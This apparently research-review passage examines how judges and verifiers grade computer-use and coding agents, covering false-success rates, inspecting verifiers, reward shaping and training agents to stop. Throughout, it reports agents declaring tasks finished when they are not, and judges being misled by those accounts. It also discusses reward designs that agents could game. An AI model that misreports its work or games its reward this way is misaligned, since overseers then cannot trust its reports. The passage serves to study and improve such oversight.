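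The annotators changed 34 outcome judgements after seeing the verifier's reasoning, 31 of them from success to failure. Some changes were clearly corrections. One annotator had passed a run meant to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several requirements, then learned from the verifier's reasoning that the results showed a cheaper one. In other cases, the annotators may simply have deferred to a detailed explanation. It is safer to conclude that people usually accept the verifier's verdict once they have read its reasons. The 1% figure also needs some caution, because the developers used the 140 runs to refine the verifier.

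### A newer model in an older judge

The Universal Verifier runs on GPT-5.2, so its advantage might come from the model rather than the procedure. To test this, Rosset and colleagues ran two older judges on GPT-5.2. The WebVoyager judge reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge selects the screenshots that seem most relevant to the task and reads them with the agent's actions. The table gives their errors on the outcome verdict.

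| Judge | Model | False positives, 140 runs | False negatives, 140 runs | False positives, 106 runs | False negatives, 106 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

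With the newer model, GPT-5.2, both judges made fewer false positives but more false negatives on both sets. Kappa improved in three of the four comparisons, so GPT-5.2 did help, but much of the change came from the judges being stricter. The exception was WebJudge on the 140 runs, where kappa fell from 0.44 to 0.33.

On those 140 runs, the Universal Verifier has fewer false positives and fewer false negatives than either upgraded judge, which is good evidence that its procedure matters. On the other 106, it has far fewer false positives but wrongly rejects slightly more successful runs. The comparison on these 106 runs is imprecise because they include fewer than 20 successes.

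### Judges that believe the agent

OSReward is a broader and less encouraging test. It contains 1,019 runs on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, made by agents from four model families. Three people labelled each run independently, and senior reviewers settled the disagreements. Sun and colleagues tested 27 models as judges. For each run, the judge read the last five screenshots and all of the agent's actions and stated reasoning.

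Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with 89.7% of its verdicts correct. On a subset of 284 hard runs, its accuracy fell to 69.7%, and the judges averaged 52%. About 70% of the hard runs are failures, so a judge that rejected every run would have matched Claude's score, but it would be useless for training because it would never accept a success. Claude accepted 69.8% of the successful hard runs and rejected 69.7% of the failed ones.

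Sun and colleagues chose these runs mostly from those the human annotators had disagreed on, and deliberately included more failures. The subset therefore shows how judges handle difficult cases, but it doesn't measure how often they err on ordinary ones. Claude Opus 4.8 dates from May 2026, so newer models may do better.

Every judge's most common mistake is accepting an incomplete task, which accounts for two-thirds of all errors. False positives outnumber false negatives by about three to one, or two to one among the strongest judges. Qwen3-VL-30B was the most extreme, accepting 98.5% of the failed hard runs. Many failed hard runs end with the agent announcing that it has finished, which is the false success described earlier.

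Judges seem to make this mistake because they rely heavily on the agent's written record. When Sun and colleagues removed the agent's actions and reasoning, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of verdicts changed. Changing which final screenshots the judge saw moved accuracy by less than half a point. In one false success, the task required running `git status`. The agent never visibly ran it and no output appeared, but its account of the run misled judges.

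Judges are less accurate without the written record, so hiding it doesn't solve the problem. The record contains useful facts, such as what the agent typed into a web form, that the last few screenshots may not show. Removing only the agent's reasoning and keeping its actions lowered accuracy by just 1.8 points. This suggests that most of the useful information is in the actions, though the experiment doesn't show how many false successes a judge would catch without the reasoning.

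The Universal Verifier's two rounds of scoring address this weakness because the screenshots can override the agent's claims. OSReward didn't test the verifier, so its performance on these runs is unknown. The verifier also can't recover evidence that never appeared on screen. *VeriCUA* fills that gap by inspecting the finished environment.

Adding computation helps little. Longer reasoning raised a weak judge's accuracy by 2.8 points, but Claude Opus 4.6's by only 0.4. A majority vote of the three best judges was only about one point better than the best judge alone, because strong judges tend to fail on the same runs. In 99% of cases, at least one of the 27 judges gave the right verdict, but voting doesn't reveal which one.

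Dividing the work among several models is more promising. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model picks out the milestones a run must reach, such as opening the camera and then taking the photo. A second compares the screenshots before and after each milestone. A third looks for gaps, such as a missing check that the final change persisted, and can send the milestones back for revision. A fourth then gives the verdict.

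On 1,409 runs from five benchmarks, this method was 7.7 points more accurate on average than a judge that reads only the last two screens. When Li and colleagues used it as the reward for reinforcement learning, results on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks, improved by 10.3%. The labels for the 1,409 runs came from the benchmarks' own checks, so some of the judges' apparent errors may be errors in the checks.

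### Training a cheaper and stricter judge

The most accurate judges are expensive. Sun and colleagues calculate that a modest training run with 200 updates, 16 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task needs 51,200 verdicts, which would cost about $4,000 from Claude Opus 4.8 at list prices. They therefore trained two open models, both called OS-Shepherd, to judge attempts for much less.

Labelling enough runs by hand would have cost too much, so they used strong model judges as annotators. They collected about 320,000 verdicts and kept a run only if its judges were almost unanimous. From the remaining runs, about 70,000, they produced 96,600 training examples, each containing a verdict and the reasoning behind it. The models first learned to imitate these examples.

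The second stage targeted false successes. The researchers looked for runs that the model judged wrongly by default but sometimes judged correctly over repeated attempts. Such runs suit GRPO, which needs groups with mixed results. The training used about 3,100 runs, most of them false successes. A correct verdict earned a reward of 1, a wrong one in the required format earned 0.1, and anything in the wrong format earned 0.

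The table compares the smaller OS-Shepherd model, which has 9 billion parameters, with its starting point and with Claude.

| Judge | Accuracy, all runs | Accuracy, hard runs | Hard failures rejected | Hard successes accepted | Cost of 51,200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 76.7% | 39.4% | 14.1% | 97.7% | about $68 |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 60.2% | 57.6% | 66.3% | about $68 |
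| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% | about $4,000 |

Training made the model much better at rejecting failures, but it also rejects about a third of the hard successes, up from 2.3%. Some of the accuracy gain on the hard runs comes from rejecting more runs in a set that is mostly failures. The average of the last two percentages in the model's row, which removes this effect, rose less, from 55.9% to 61.9%. Sun and colleagues say that the reinforcement learning stage mostly changed which errors the model makes, not how many. The change may still be worthwhile for a developer who cares most about avoiding false successes.

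The larger model, with 35 billion parameters, did only slightly better on the hard runs. The labels may be limiting it. Requiring near-unanimity filters out the mistakes of a single judge, but strong judges share many mistakes, and a failed run that they all wrongly accept enters the training data as a success. The filter also discards disputed runs, which a judge could probably learn the most from.

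### Using a judge to choose training runs

A judge can also select the runs that an agent imitates. For Fara-1.5, Awadallah and colleagues had an agent based on GPT-5.4 attempt tasks, then trained smaller models on its accepted runs using supervised training without reinforcement learning. A run has to pass three filters, one for correctness, one for efficiency, and one for permission and missing user information.

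On live websites, the correctness filter requires a process score of at least 0.8 from the Universal Verifier and doesn't use the outcome verdict. A run that handled a login wall well can therefore be accepted as correct and enter the training data without having completed the user's task. This is reasonable if the aim is to teach good behaviour.

Awadallah and colleagues also built six synthetic websites, including an email service and a calendar, whose databases they control. If a task is meant to change something, a program lists every database row that differs after the run, and a model judge decides whether the agent made the requested changes and no others. If the task only asks for information, the filter compares the agent's answer with one prepared in advance. Awadallah and colleagues consider the database comparison less error-prone than the Universal Verifier and prefer synthetic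 tasks where possible. The Universal Verifier remains useful for the live web, where they have no database to read.

The efficiency filter targets successful runs that contain loops, needless clicks or repeated checks of finished work. Another judge identifies the wasted actions and rates each run from 1 to 5, and only runs rated 4 or 5 remain. This could help the agent learn when to stop, because it removes examples in which the agent keeps checking a finished task.

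The 9-billion-parameter Fara-1.5 model completed 63.4% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on live websites, compared with 34.1% for Fara-7B. But the underlying model, the teacher and the training tasks also changed, so it is unclear how much the filters contributed.

### Training the judge and the agent together

As an agent improves, it may learn to produce runs that look convincing to a fixed judge. *Double-Helix Co-Training for Computer-Use Generator and Verifier Models* therefore alternates between training the judge and training the agent. At a given point in a task, the judge learns to prefer the action from a trusted demonstration over the one the agent would have taken. The agent then trains on the judge's scores, and the judge trains again using the updated agent's actions as the alternatives. Limits on the size of each update keep the process stable.

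The judge scores individual steps, and the reward for the whole run is the lowest of those scores or a smoothed version of it. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the run receives 0.2 instead of the average of 0.67. This makes it harder for many good steps to outweigh one serious mistake, such as never submitting the form. But one wrongly low score can also give a good run a low reward.

The method's judge achieved state-of-the-art precision on AgentRewardBench, a set of 1,302 expert-labeled web runs. Precision is the share of accepted runs that succeeded, so higher precision means a smaller share of them are false successes. The evidence for the agent is weaker because two of its three tests, ScreenSpot-V2 and ScreenSpot-Pro, measure whether it can locate the right element on a screen, not whether it can complete a task. Treating the demonstration as the better action is also risky, since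 the agent's alternative may be a valid way to reach the same result.

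## The case for verifiers that inspect the finished environment

A user asks an agent to turn on Do Not Disturb on an Ubuntu computer. The agent opens the notification panel and clicks the switch, but the panel closes and the next screenshot shows only the desktop. The agent then reports success. The recording doesn't show whether the click worked, so even the best model judge would have to guess.

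Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, gave this run to an inspecting verifier. The recorded screenshots were inconclusive, so the verifier took a new one and saw a software update notification, which Do Not Disturb should have hidden. After opening the wrong menu, it found the notification panel, where the Do Not Disturb switch was still off. It confirmed this with several terminal commands and rejected the run.

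The same problem arises whenever the result is a saved file or a stored setting. A state check could read these too, but someone has to write one for each task, while an inspecting verifier selects what to read itself.

This approach depends on checking a task being easier than doing it. An agent buying a book has to search, order and pay, while a verifier only has to open the order page. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference by giving the same phone agent both kinds of task. On AndroidWorld, the agent completed 66.7% of the checking tasks in an average of 6.2 steps, compared with 53.6% of the ordinary tasks in an average of 14.7 steps.

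### How much inspection adds

Cui and colleagues' verifier works in three stages and stops as soon as it has enough evidence. It first reads the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions that leaves out the agent's plans and intentions. If it needs more evidence, it looks up earlier screenshots. It runs commands or operates the software only if those screenshots aren't enough.

To test it, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempt 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks, and they used the same model in every verifier.

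| Verifier | Inspects the environment | Agreement with test scripts | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the last 15 screenshots | no | 77.2% | 83.7% |
| Same, plus the full list of actions | no | 78.1% | 84.7% |
| Dai and colleagues | yes | 80.2% | 87.3% |
| Cui and colleagues | yes | 83.1% | 92.9% |

Agreement is higher in the last column mainly because the scripts had rejected 34 runs that both human annotators accepted.

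An ablation gives a better estimate of what inspection itself contributes. Without the tools for inspecting the environment, the verifier's agreement with the scripts fell from 83.1% to 78.5%, about the same as the judges that only read the recording. Most of the benefit came from clicking through the software. Agreement fell to 79.4% when the verifier couldn't do this, but only to 82.0% when it couldn't use terminal commands and Python.

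*Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gain on 321 desktop runs. GPT-5.5 judged 78.5% of them correctly from the first and last screenshots, and 86.9% when it could also inspect the computer. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models as verifiers on search, database and desktop tasks, using F1, a score that combines precision with the share of successes accepted. Access to the environment raised their average F1 by 0.13, but only to 0.72.

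### How VeriCUA decides what to inspect

An inspecting verifier has to choose what to look for and when to stop. When GPT-5.4 verified a task that required adding notes to every slide in a presentation, it requested a slide-by-slide comparison, and the inspection kept scrolling without reaching a verdict. A better approach is to look for one slide without notes, since finding one is enough to fail the run.

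*VeriCUA* trains a model to make these choices. It has two parts, a trained Judge and a frozen Probe. A separate system from Google and the University of Hong Kong, discussed below, has the same name.

The Judge reads the task, the agent's actions and its latest screenshots, then writes a short list of checks. It marks each one satisfied, violated or unresolved. The run passes if every check is satisfied and fails if any is violated. Otherwise, the Judge sends the unresolved checks to the Probe, a model that can operate the software. The Probe explores for up to 15 steps and returns an updated status for each check, with screenshots as evidence. The Judge then gives a verdict or requests a second and final round.

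Because the Probe never changes during training, any improvement must come from the Judge. Much of it comes from how the Judge words its checks. In one task, the agent had to disable LibreOffice's Presenter Console feature. The trained Judge named the setting and the menu that contains it, and the Probe found it in two steps. When an untrained judge named only the setting, the Probe failed to find it in nine steps.

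### One attempt per finished environment

*VeriCUA* allows only one verification attempt per finished environment. GRPO, described earlier, would otherwise be a natural way to train the Judge, but it needs several attempts at verifying the same finished run so that it can reinforce the better ones.

A developer can reload the saved state where an agent's task begins, but a verifier has to start from whatever state the agent left behind. Repeating the agent's actions may not reproduce that state, because software doesn't always respond the same way. Two environments can also look identical on screen when one has an unsaved edit. Once the Probe has clicked around in an environment, the next attempt would start from a different state.

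*VeriCUA* therefore uses the GRPO formula to compare each verdict with verdicts on other runs in the same training batch. This comparison is noisier because a correct verdict on an obvious failure earns the same reward as one on a difficult case.

A single attempt also doesn't show whether the Judge would have reached the same verdict without the Probe. To compensate, the reward depends on whether the Judge used the Probe as well as on whether its verdict was correct.

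| Verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Incorrect | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or invalid | −1.0 | −1.0 |

We can use these numbers to calculate how confident the Judge should be before it stops. Let p be the probability that its immediate verdict is correct. Answering now earns 1.0p − 0.7(1 − p) on average, or 1.7p − 0.7. Probing earns 0.7 if it guarantees a correct verdict, so the Judge should answer immediately only if p is above about 0.82. If verdicts after probing are right 90% of the time, probing earns 0.6 and the threshold falls to about 0.76.

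A Judge that is only 50% confident earns more on average after an uninformative probe (0.2) than by answering immediately (0.15), because the schedule penalizes a wrong verdict less after probing. The penalty for unresolved verdicts partly offsets this odd effect.

Whether a verifier is limited to a single attempt depends on the available tools. Google's *VeriCUA* saves a snapshot of the Android emulator when the agent finishes and restores it in about 15 seconds, so several verification attempts can start from the same state. Cui and colleagues warn that snapshots of full virtual machines are slow to restore and take up a lot of storage.

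### How often the trained Judge is right

Before reinforcement learning, the Judge learned to imitate about 1,270 verification attempts by a stronger model, Kimi-K2.6, all of which had ended in the correct verdict. Both training stages used only OSWorld tasks. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the benchmarks' own executable checks on 414 desktop, 100 mobile and 100 web runs. All the judges could use a Probe.

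| Judge | Desktop | Mobile | Web | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, prompted | 73.73% | 73.50% | 61.50% | 69.58% |
| Kimi-K2.6, prompted | 75.85% | 74.00% | 59.00% | 69.62% |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 81.88% | 64.00% | 58.50% | 68.13% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | 82.00% | 77.50% | 62.75% | 74.08% |

The prompted judges, from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4, all average between 68% and 70%. *VeriCUA* concludes that the verification strategy matters more than model size. The results by platform support a narrower claim. On desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 scored about 8 points higher than the small prompted judge and was practically level with the trained Judge. The trained Judge's advantage there is efficiency, since it used 56.9% fewer Probe tokens than GPT-5.4 with added examples. Its higher average comes mostly from mobile tasks, where GPT-5.4 did unusually badly.

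On the desktop runs, imitation raised the small judge's agreement from 73.73% to 79.41%, and reinforcement learning added another 2.59 points. When the researchers barred the trained Judge from using the Probe, its agreement fell to 74.09%. Some of that drop may come from runs where it answered "uncertain", which can't match a yes-or-no label.

Even with training, about a quarter of the Judge's verdicts disagree with the executable checks, and more than a third do on the web. Some of these disagreements come from errors in the checks. In Google's tests on OSWorld, about 18 of the 28 runs that *VeriCUA* seemed to have wrongly accepted were in fact successes. But errors in the checks are unlikely to explain the whole gap on the web, where 62.75% agreement is not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

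### Training an agent on these verdicts

*VeriCUA* also used the frozen Judge and Probe as the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter agent with GRPO. After training, the agent solved 132 of 280 OSWorld tasks (47.14%) at least once in four attempts, up from 123 (43.93%). The percentage-point gain was larger on held-out multi-application tasks. An agent trained on verdicts from the prompted version of the verifier solved 128, so training the verifier accounts for four of the nine additional tasks.

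This is weak evidence for inspection itself, because the trained Judge tried to use the Probe in only 4.28% of cases during the agent's training. Its rewards still agreed with the executable checks more often than the prompted version's did (81.4% versus 77.8%), and it missed fewer successes. But most of its verdicts came from reading the recording, so the improvement probably did too.

Cui and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an open computer-use agent, on about 6,000 synthetic tasks, changing only the verifier between runs. The agent's success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with their verifier and to 30.5% with Dai and colleagues' verifier. Agents trained with judges that only read the recording all performed worse than these two.

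Rewards from inspection also seem to train agents almost as well as hand-written state checks do. In Shi and colleagues' experiment with the Interactive Reward Agent, an agent trained on rewards from OSWorld's own scripts reached 34.9%, and one trained on the inspecting verifier's rewards reached 34.0%. A third agent reached 33.5% after training on generated tasks that had no scripts, which is when a developer would most need an inspecting verifier.

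### When looking changes the result

A verifier that can click can also alter the work it is grading. Tests of the Interactive Reward Agent suggest that this happens often enough to matter. Shi and colleagues ran the benchmark's scripts after each verifier had finished and used the results as the correct answers. The scripts counted 171 successes among the 321 runs after judges that only read screenshots, but only 152 after the GPT-5.5 verifier had inspected the same runs.

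Some of the 19 lost successes may come from small differences when the researchers replayed the runs, but the researchers acknowledge that inspection can alter the environment. Running the script after the inspection can also make the verifier look more accurate than it is. If the verifier spoils a correct result and then rejects it, the script will also record a failure. *VeriCUA*, the system with the trained Judge, avoids this by recording the executable outcome before the Probe starts its inspection.

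One of Shi and colleagues' failed cases shows that access to the environment isn't enough. The user asked for a picture to be mirrored, and the agent stopped with the save dialog still open. The verifier tried to dismiss the dialog to see the picture, found the flip in the undo history, and accepted the run even though the mirrored picture was never saved. It could have checked the file, but it had decided that the task didn't require saving.

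Developers can instruct a verifier not to change anything, as the researchers who trained the Judge did with their Probe. Google's *VeriCUA* enforces the rule in software. Its verifier has only a fixed set of tools for reading files, databases, settings and the screen, and the system compares the relevant stored data before and after each inspection. This is safer, but the verifier can't click, which was the most useful ability in Cui and colleagues' experiment. VeriCUA's verifier couldn't open the notification panel to check the Do Not Disturb switch, though it might be able to read the stored setting.

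Reading stored data can still reveal errors that other checks miss. In one of Google's tests, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. A judge that saw the final screenshot accepted the run, and so did a script that a model had written for the task. Google's verifier found the extra clips in the phone's media store and rejected the run.

### Time, cost and abstention

One pass of Google's verifier takes about 100 seconds. At that rate, the 51,200 verdicts in the modest training run described earlier would take about 1,400 machine-hours. Many machines can share the work, but each has to keep a finished environment available until its inspection ends.

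With GPT-5.5, the Interactive Reward Agent used a median of 14,900 tokens per verdict but a mean of 59,500, because a few inspections were very long. Judging from two screenshots took about 3,000. Calling the Probe only when the recording leaves a real doubt, as the trained Judge learns to do, is therefore an important way to save tokens.

Inspection also doesn't always show whether a run succeeded, and a verifier that has to give a verdict anyway may treat missing evidence as proof of failure. Google's *VeriCUA* can abstain. On AndroidWorld it gave a verdict on 82% of runs and was right on 95.1% of those. On OSWorld it gave a verdict on 78% and was right on 88.7% of those.

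Abstention works well when a developer is choosing runs for an agent to imitate, since leaving out a good run only reduces the training data. It is riskier in reinforcement learning if each abstention counts as a failure. On ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software, that rule would give no reward to 40% of the successful runs, and GRPO would then make the correct actions in them less likely.

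## The case for training the agent itself to stop

A state check examines only the end result, so it can give full credit to a run that continues after the task is finished. Suppose the agent places the correct logo order, then scrolls up and down the confirmation page until it reaches the step limit. The database still holds exactly one order, so the run gets the same score as one that ended promptly with `done()`.

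Coding agents, which fix bugs by editing a program's source files, have the same problem. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) describes two agents that make the same correct edit at step 10. One submits it immediately and the other works for 40 more steps, yet both get the same credit. *StainFlow* (2026) likewise notes that an outcome reward can't penalize detours in a successful run by a phone agent.

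An outcome reward therefore teaches an agent to stop only if the verifier requires the stop action, if extra steps reduce the reward, or if extra actions spoil the result, as placing a second order would. The last incentive is often weak because most overruns do no harm. In the main experiments by Cim and colleagues, at least half of the steps in a typical successful run by one model came after the first correct version of the code. For another model, more than a third did. But only 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct version later broke it and failed.

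Finishing a task and recognizing that it is done also seem to be separate abilities. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that move through simulated environments and must report when they have reached a goal. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 attempts but never reported it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the goal without reporting it in only four attempts.

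### When stopping is right

An agent can rarely be certain that a task is complete, so it has to weigh the benefit of more work against the cost. Let q be the chance that the task is complete now, and s the chance that it will be complete if the agent does some more work and then stops. Let c be the cost of that work, as a fraction of the value of a completed task. Stopping now is worth q on average, and continuing is worth s − c. The agent should therefore stop when q is at least s − c, which is the same as

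s − q ≤ c

Suppose the agent has submitted an order form but hasn't seen a confirmation, so q is 0.8. Opening the order page and fixing any problem would raise q to 0.95 but incur a penalty of 0.06. The gain of 0.15 is larger than the penalty, so the agent should continue. It can expect 0.89 from continuing and 0.80 from stopping.

More work can repair an unfinished task, but it can also spoil a finished one. If f is the chance of the first and b the chance of the second, then

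s − q = (1 − q) × f − q × b

The example fits f = 0.8 and b = 0.0125. With those values and the same penalty for extra steps, the agent should stop once q rises above about 0.91. If extra steps carry no penalty, as under a plain outcome reward, it should stop only when more work is at least as likely to spoil the result as to repair it.

The rule so far treats a false success as no worse than any other failure. If wrongly declaring the task complete carries an extra penalty d, the agent should stop only when (s − q) × (1 + d) is at most c. When d is 1, the threshold in the example rises from about 0.91 to about 0.95.

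In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) provide data for estimating s − q for coding agents. They recorded complete runs of Qwen3.6-27B in two scaffolds, the programs that pass the model's commands to the computer. They then worked out what would have happened if the agent had stopped once its own tests had passed twice on the same version of the code.

In one scaffold, SWE-agent, the model changed its code after that point in 40% of runs, and for every 100 changed versions, it repaired about eight more than it broke. Continuing therefore raised the chance of success by about 3.2 percentage points. In the other scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, continuing raised it by only about 0.7 points. With a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more code than they repaired, so stopping was better even without counting the extra work.

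Across the study, the benchmark's hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs in which the agent's own tests had passed. An agent that doubts its result should still continue only if the extra work is likely to fix whatever is wrong. At a cost of 0.06, Qwen should have stopped in both scaffolds.

### Making extra steps cost something

The simplest way to bring c into training is to give longer runs a smaller reward. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileRL*, train phone agents with this formula for successful runs:

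reward = 1 − α × (steps taken − steps in the shortest success) ÷ steps taken

The setting α controls how much length matters. If the shortest success takes 10 steps, another takes 20 and α is 0.5, the longer run gets 0.75. A failed run gets 0 however short it is, so the agent can't earn anything by giving up early.

This adjustment also lets GRPO learn from a group in which every attempt succeeds. Suppose seven attempts take 10 steps and one takes 20. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the 20-step attempt gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38, whatever the value of α. One failure among eight attempts would produce the same advantages, so in such a group a harmless overrun counts as heavily as a failure, even if the developer meant the penalty to be small.

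Xu and colleagues report a 71.1% success rate on AndroidWorld with the adjustment and 69.1% without it, and the adjusted agent usually needed fewer steps. They argue that equal rewards favour long runs because each step adds another term to the update. However, their GRPO loss divides each run's total by its number of steps, which should cancel that effect. The argument applies better to losses that average over all the text in a group, where a longer run carries more weight.

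*MobileGUI-RL* (Shi, Yu et al., 2025) also reduces the reward for long successes, but adds a penalty for early failures. With its limit of 25 steps, a run that fails after 5 steps receives 80% of the maximum penalty, and one that fails after 20 receives 20%. Compared with a plain reward of 1 or 0, the combination raised success on AndroidWorld from 23.5% to 30.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 35.5% to 44.8% for a larger one. The experiment changes both parts at once, so it doesn't show how much the early-failure penalty helps. The penalty also discourages an agent that is going to fail from admitting it early, because the agent loses less if it uses up its remaining steps.

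A poorly designed length bonus can encourage the agent to stop too early. In *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), half the reward is the share of necessary sub-goals the agent reached, and the other half is the number of necessary sub-goals divided by the number of steps taken. Suppose a task has six sub-goals. A run that reaches all of them in 12 steps scores 0.75. A run that reaches one and stops after two steps scores 1.58, because the printed formula doesn't cap the second half. Even with a cap, the run that stopped early would score 0.58, slightly more than a run that reaches all six sub-goals in 40 steps. The formulas from Xu and Shi avoid this problem by giving the bonus only to successful runs.

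Developers can also penalize each kind of stopping error separately. *Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025) trains a model to move a cursor to a given element on the screen and then stop. One penalty applies if the cursor stops outside the target, and another if it passes over the target and ends up outside. These penalties are easy to compute because the training data contain the target's position. To apply similar penalties to a whole task, the developer would need to know when the work became complete, for example from a time-stamped log of database changes.

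None of the phone experiments measures stopping separately. A shorter run may mean that the agent stopped sooner or that it found a more direct route.

### Teaching a stop the agent never tries

Telling an agent to stop, without changing the model, helps only a little. Yang and colleagues replaced the last step of their agent's instructions with an order to submit once the relevant tests passed, which cut the cost by only 8.4%. When they asked the agent at its first passing test whether to submit, its answer was yes 6% to 7% of the time. In most cases where it continued, its code was already correct.

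In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in agents using a broken search tool. The agents judged its results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But even after five such judgments in a row, five of the seven agents rarely stopped searching and answered, doing so on at most 7% of questions. Reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily close this gap, since a search agent trained that way also largely failed to stop based on the evidence.

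In a July 2026 study, Sahu and Pandey test whether training can teach an agent to stop. They use the Holo3 agent and the Fiverr replica described at the start, along with similar replicas of LinkedIn, Indeed, Shopify and Mercor.

A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, serves as the completion verifier. It reads the task and the current screenshot, then judges whether the task is complete, gives its evidence and recommends the agent's next action. When the researchers added this advice to the agent's prompt, the agent corrected the mistake on Fiverr. On Indeed, the agent did not follow the advice, even when it included the exact coordinates to click, because the agent wrongly treated the filter for remote jobs as already on.

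They therefore trained the agent with a loss that has two terms:

loss = GRPO term + σ(−A ÷ τ) × distillation term

The GRPO term compares individual steps within a group instead of whole attempts. It uses the verifier's step rewards, described earlier. A is the step's advantage over the rest of its group. The distillation term trains the agent to imitate the verifier's recommended action on the same screen.

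The function σ turns any number into a weight between 0 and 1, and τ sets how sharply that weight changes with the advantage. If τ is 1, a step with an advantage of −1 gets a distillation weight of 0.73, and a step with an advantage of +1 gets 0.27. The agent therefore imitates the verifier most strongly where its own action was poor. For example, if the agent scrolls after placing the order, the GRPO term makes scrolling on that screen less likely and the distillation term makes `done()` more likely.

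To find out which term matters, Sahu and Pandey trained versions of the agent with each term switched off, using the same eight Fiverr frames. They then tested each version on 34 frames from fresh runs, all recorded after the order had been placed, and scored it by the share of frames on which it issued `done()`.

| Training | Share of frames with `done()` | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | – |
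| Reward only | 0.00 | 3 |
| Distillation only | 1.00 | 3 |
| Both | 0.97 | 5 |

Reward alone failed because GRPO can't reinforce an ending that the agent never tries. The untrained agent issued `done()` on none of the 15 frames the researchers examined. On average, it gave each token of that action a probability of about one in 800,000, so even 10,000 tries would probably not produce it once. Penalizing other actions frees up some probability, but most of it tends to go to actions that were already likely. The reward-only agent moved away from the harmful second purchase, but towards scrolling and clicking again.

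Distillation doesn't have this problem because the verifier supplies the missing action. Adding the reward brought no further improvement on these frames, but it may still help suppress harmful actions that the agent already takes.

Rewards may still teach an agent to stop if it already sometimes stops correctly, for instance after imitating complete runs, because GRPO then has correct stops to reinforce. Sahu and Pandey's experiment covers the harder case, in which the agent almost never stops where it should.

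### Why clicks and form entries are harder to teach

The same study tried to correct mistakes on the other sites. On Shopify, the agent typed an email address into the notes field and left the merchant's name empty. On Mercor, it got stuck on the first page of a five-page job application. The table shows how often the trained agents took the correct action on test frames. The ± figures are standard deviations across five training runs.

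| Site | Correct action | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiverr | Issue `done()` | both terms | 0.00 | 0.97 ± 0.06 |
| Shopify | Click the merchant name field | imitation only | 0.00 | 0.71 ± 0.26 |
| Indeed | Click the remote jobs filter | both terms | 0.05 | 0.53 ± 0.35 |
| Mercor | Find and fill in the headline field | imitation only | 0.00 | 0.14 ± 0.04 |

Stopping was by far the most reliable correction. On Indeed, one training run never produced the right click, while another produced it on 86% of frames. A separate analysis in the study examines why the runs differed.

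The agent learned `done()` more easily than either click, even though both clicks were far more probable before training. Sahu and Pandey attribute this to `done()` being the same short output every time, while a click needs precise coordinates and a form entry needs both the right field and suitable text. This explanation is plausible, but the four tasks also differ in their training method and number of test frames.

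A small replication on Fara-7B produced the same ranking. Imitation alone raised the share of correct stops from 0.00 to 1.00 in all three training runs, while the click reached an average of 0.81. With only 11 and 7 test frames, these results support the ranking but not the exact rates.

### Knowing how to stop and knowing when

Stopping was the right action on every frame in the `done()` test, so a model that issued `done()` on every screen, including the first, would score a perfect 1.00. The test shows that distillation can teach an agent to issue `done()`, but it doesn't show that the agent learned when to do so.

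The test frames, the training answers and the actions counted as correct all came from the completion verifier. A high score therefore means that the agent matched the verifier's output on those frames, whether or not that output was right.

After training on eight examples, the agent also issued `done()` on some screens where the task was incomplete, which is direct evidence that timing was a problem. Sahu and Pandey don't report how often this happened, but they acknowledge that their rate doesn't measure timing and propose a completion gate to catch premature stops. In complete Fiverr runs, the trained agent succeeded no more often than the untrained one.

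Even a low rate of premature stops can ruin a long task. If an agent has a 5% chance of stopping wrongly at each of the first 14 steps, it will reach the fifteenth less than half the time. A proper test should therefore include frames where the agent should continue as well as frames where it should stop.

The same is true of the training data. Yang and colleagues trained their coding agent on 215 examples of stopping and 896 of continuing. Each stopping example ended when the agent's own tests had passed twice on the same code. The continuing examples came from earlier in the runs and used the agent's own next action.

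On held-out tasks, the trained agent cut costs by 30% on average over six training runs, while its success rate fell by 1.2 percentage points. The change in success ranged from −3.1 to +1.2 points between runs, so the true loss could still exceed the study's acceptable limit of 2 points.

Their control experiments show how much the placement of the stop labels matters. When the researchers put the labels at random earlier points, the agent gave up so often that it solved only 2.2% of tasks. When they put the labels at a realistic time but not after a passing test, success fell by 14.6 points. Training on the same runs without the added labels saved nothing. The agent evidently needs to learn which evidence justifies stopping, not just roughly how long a run should last.

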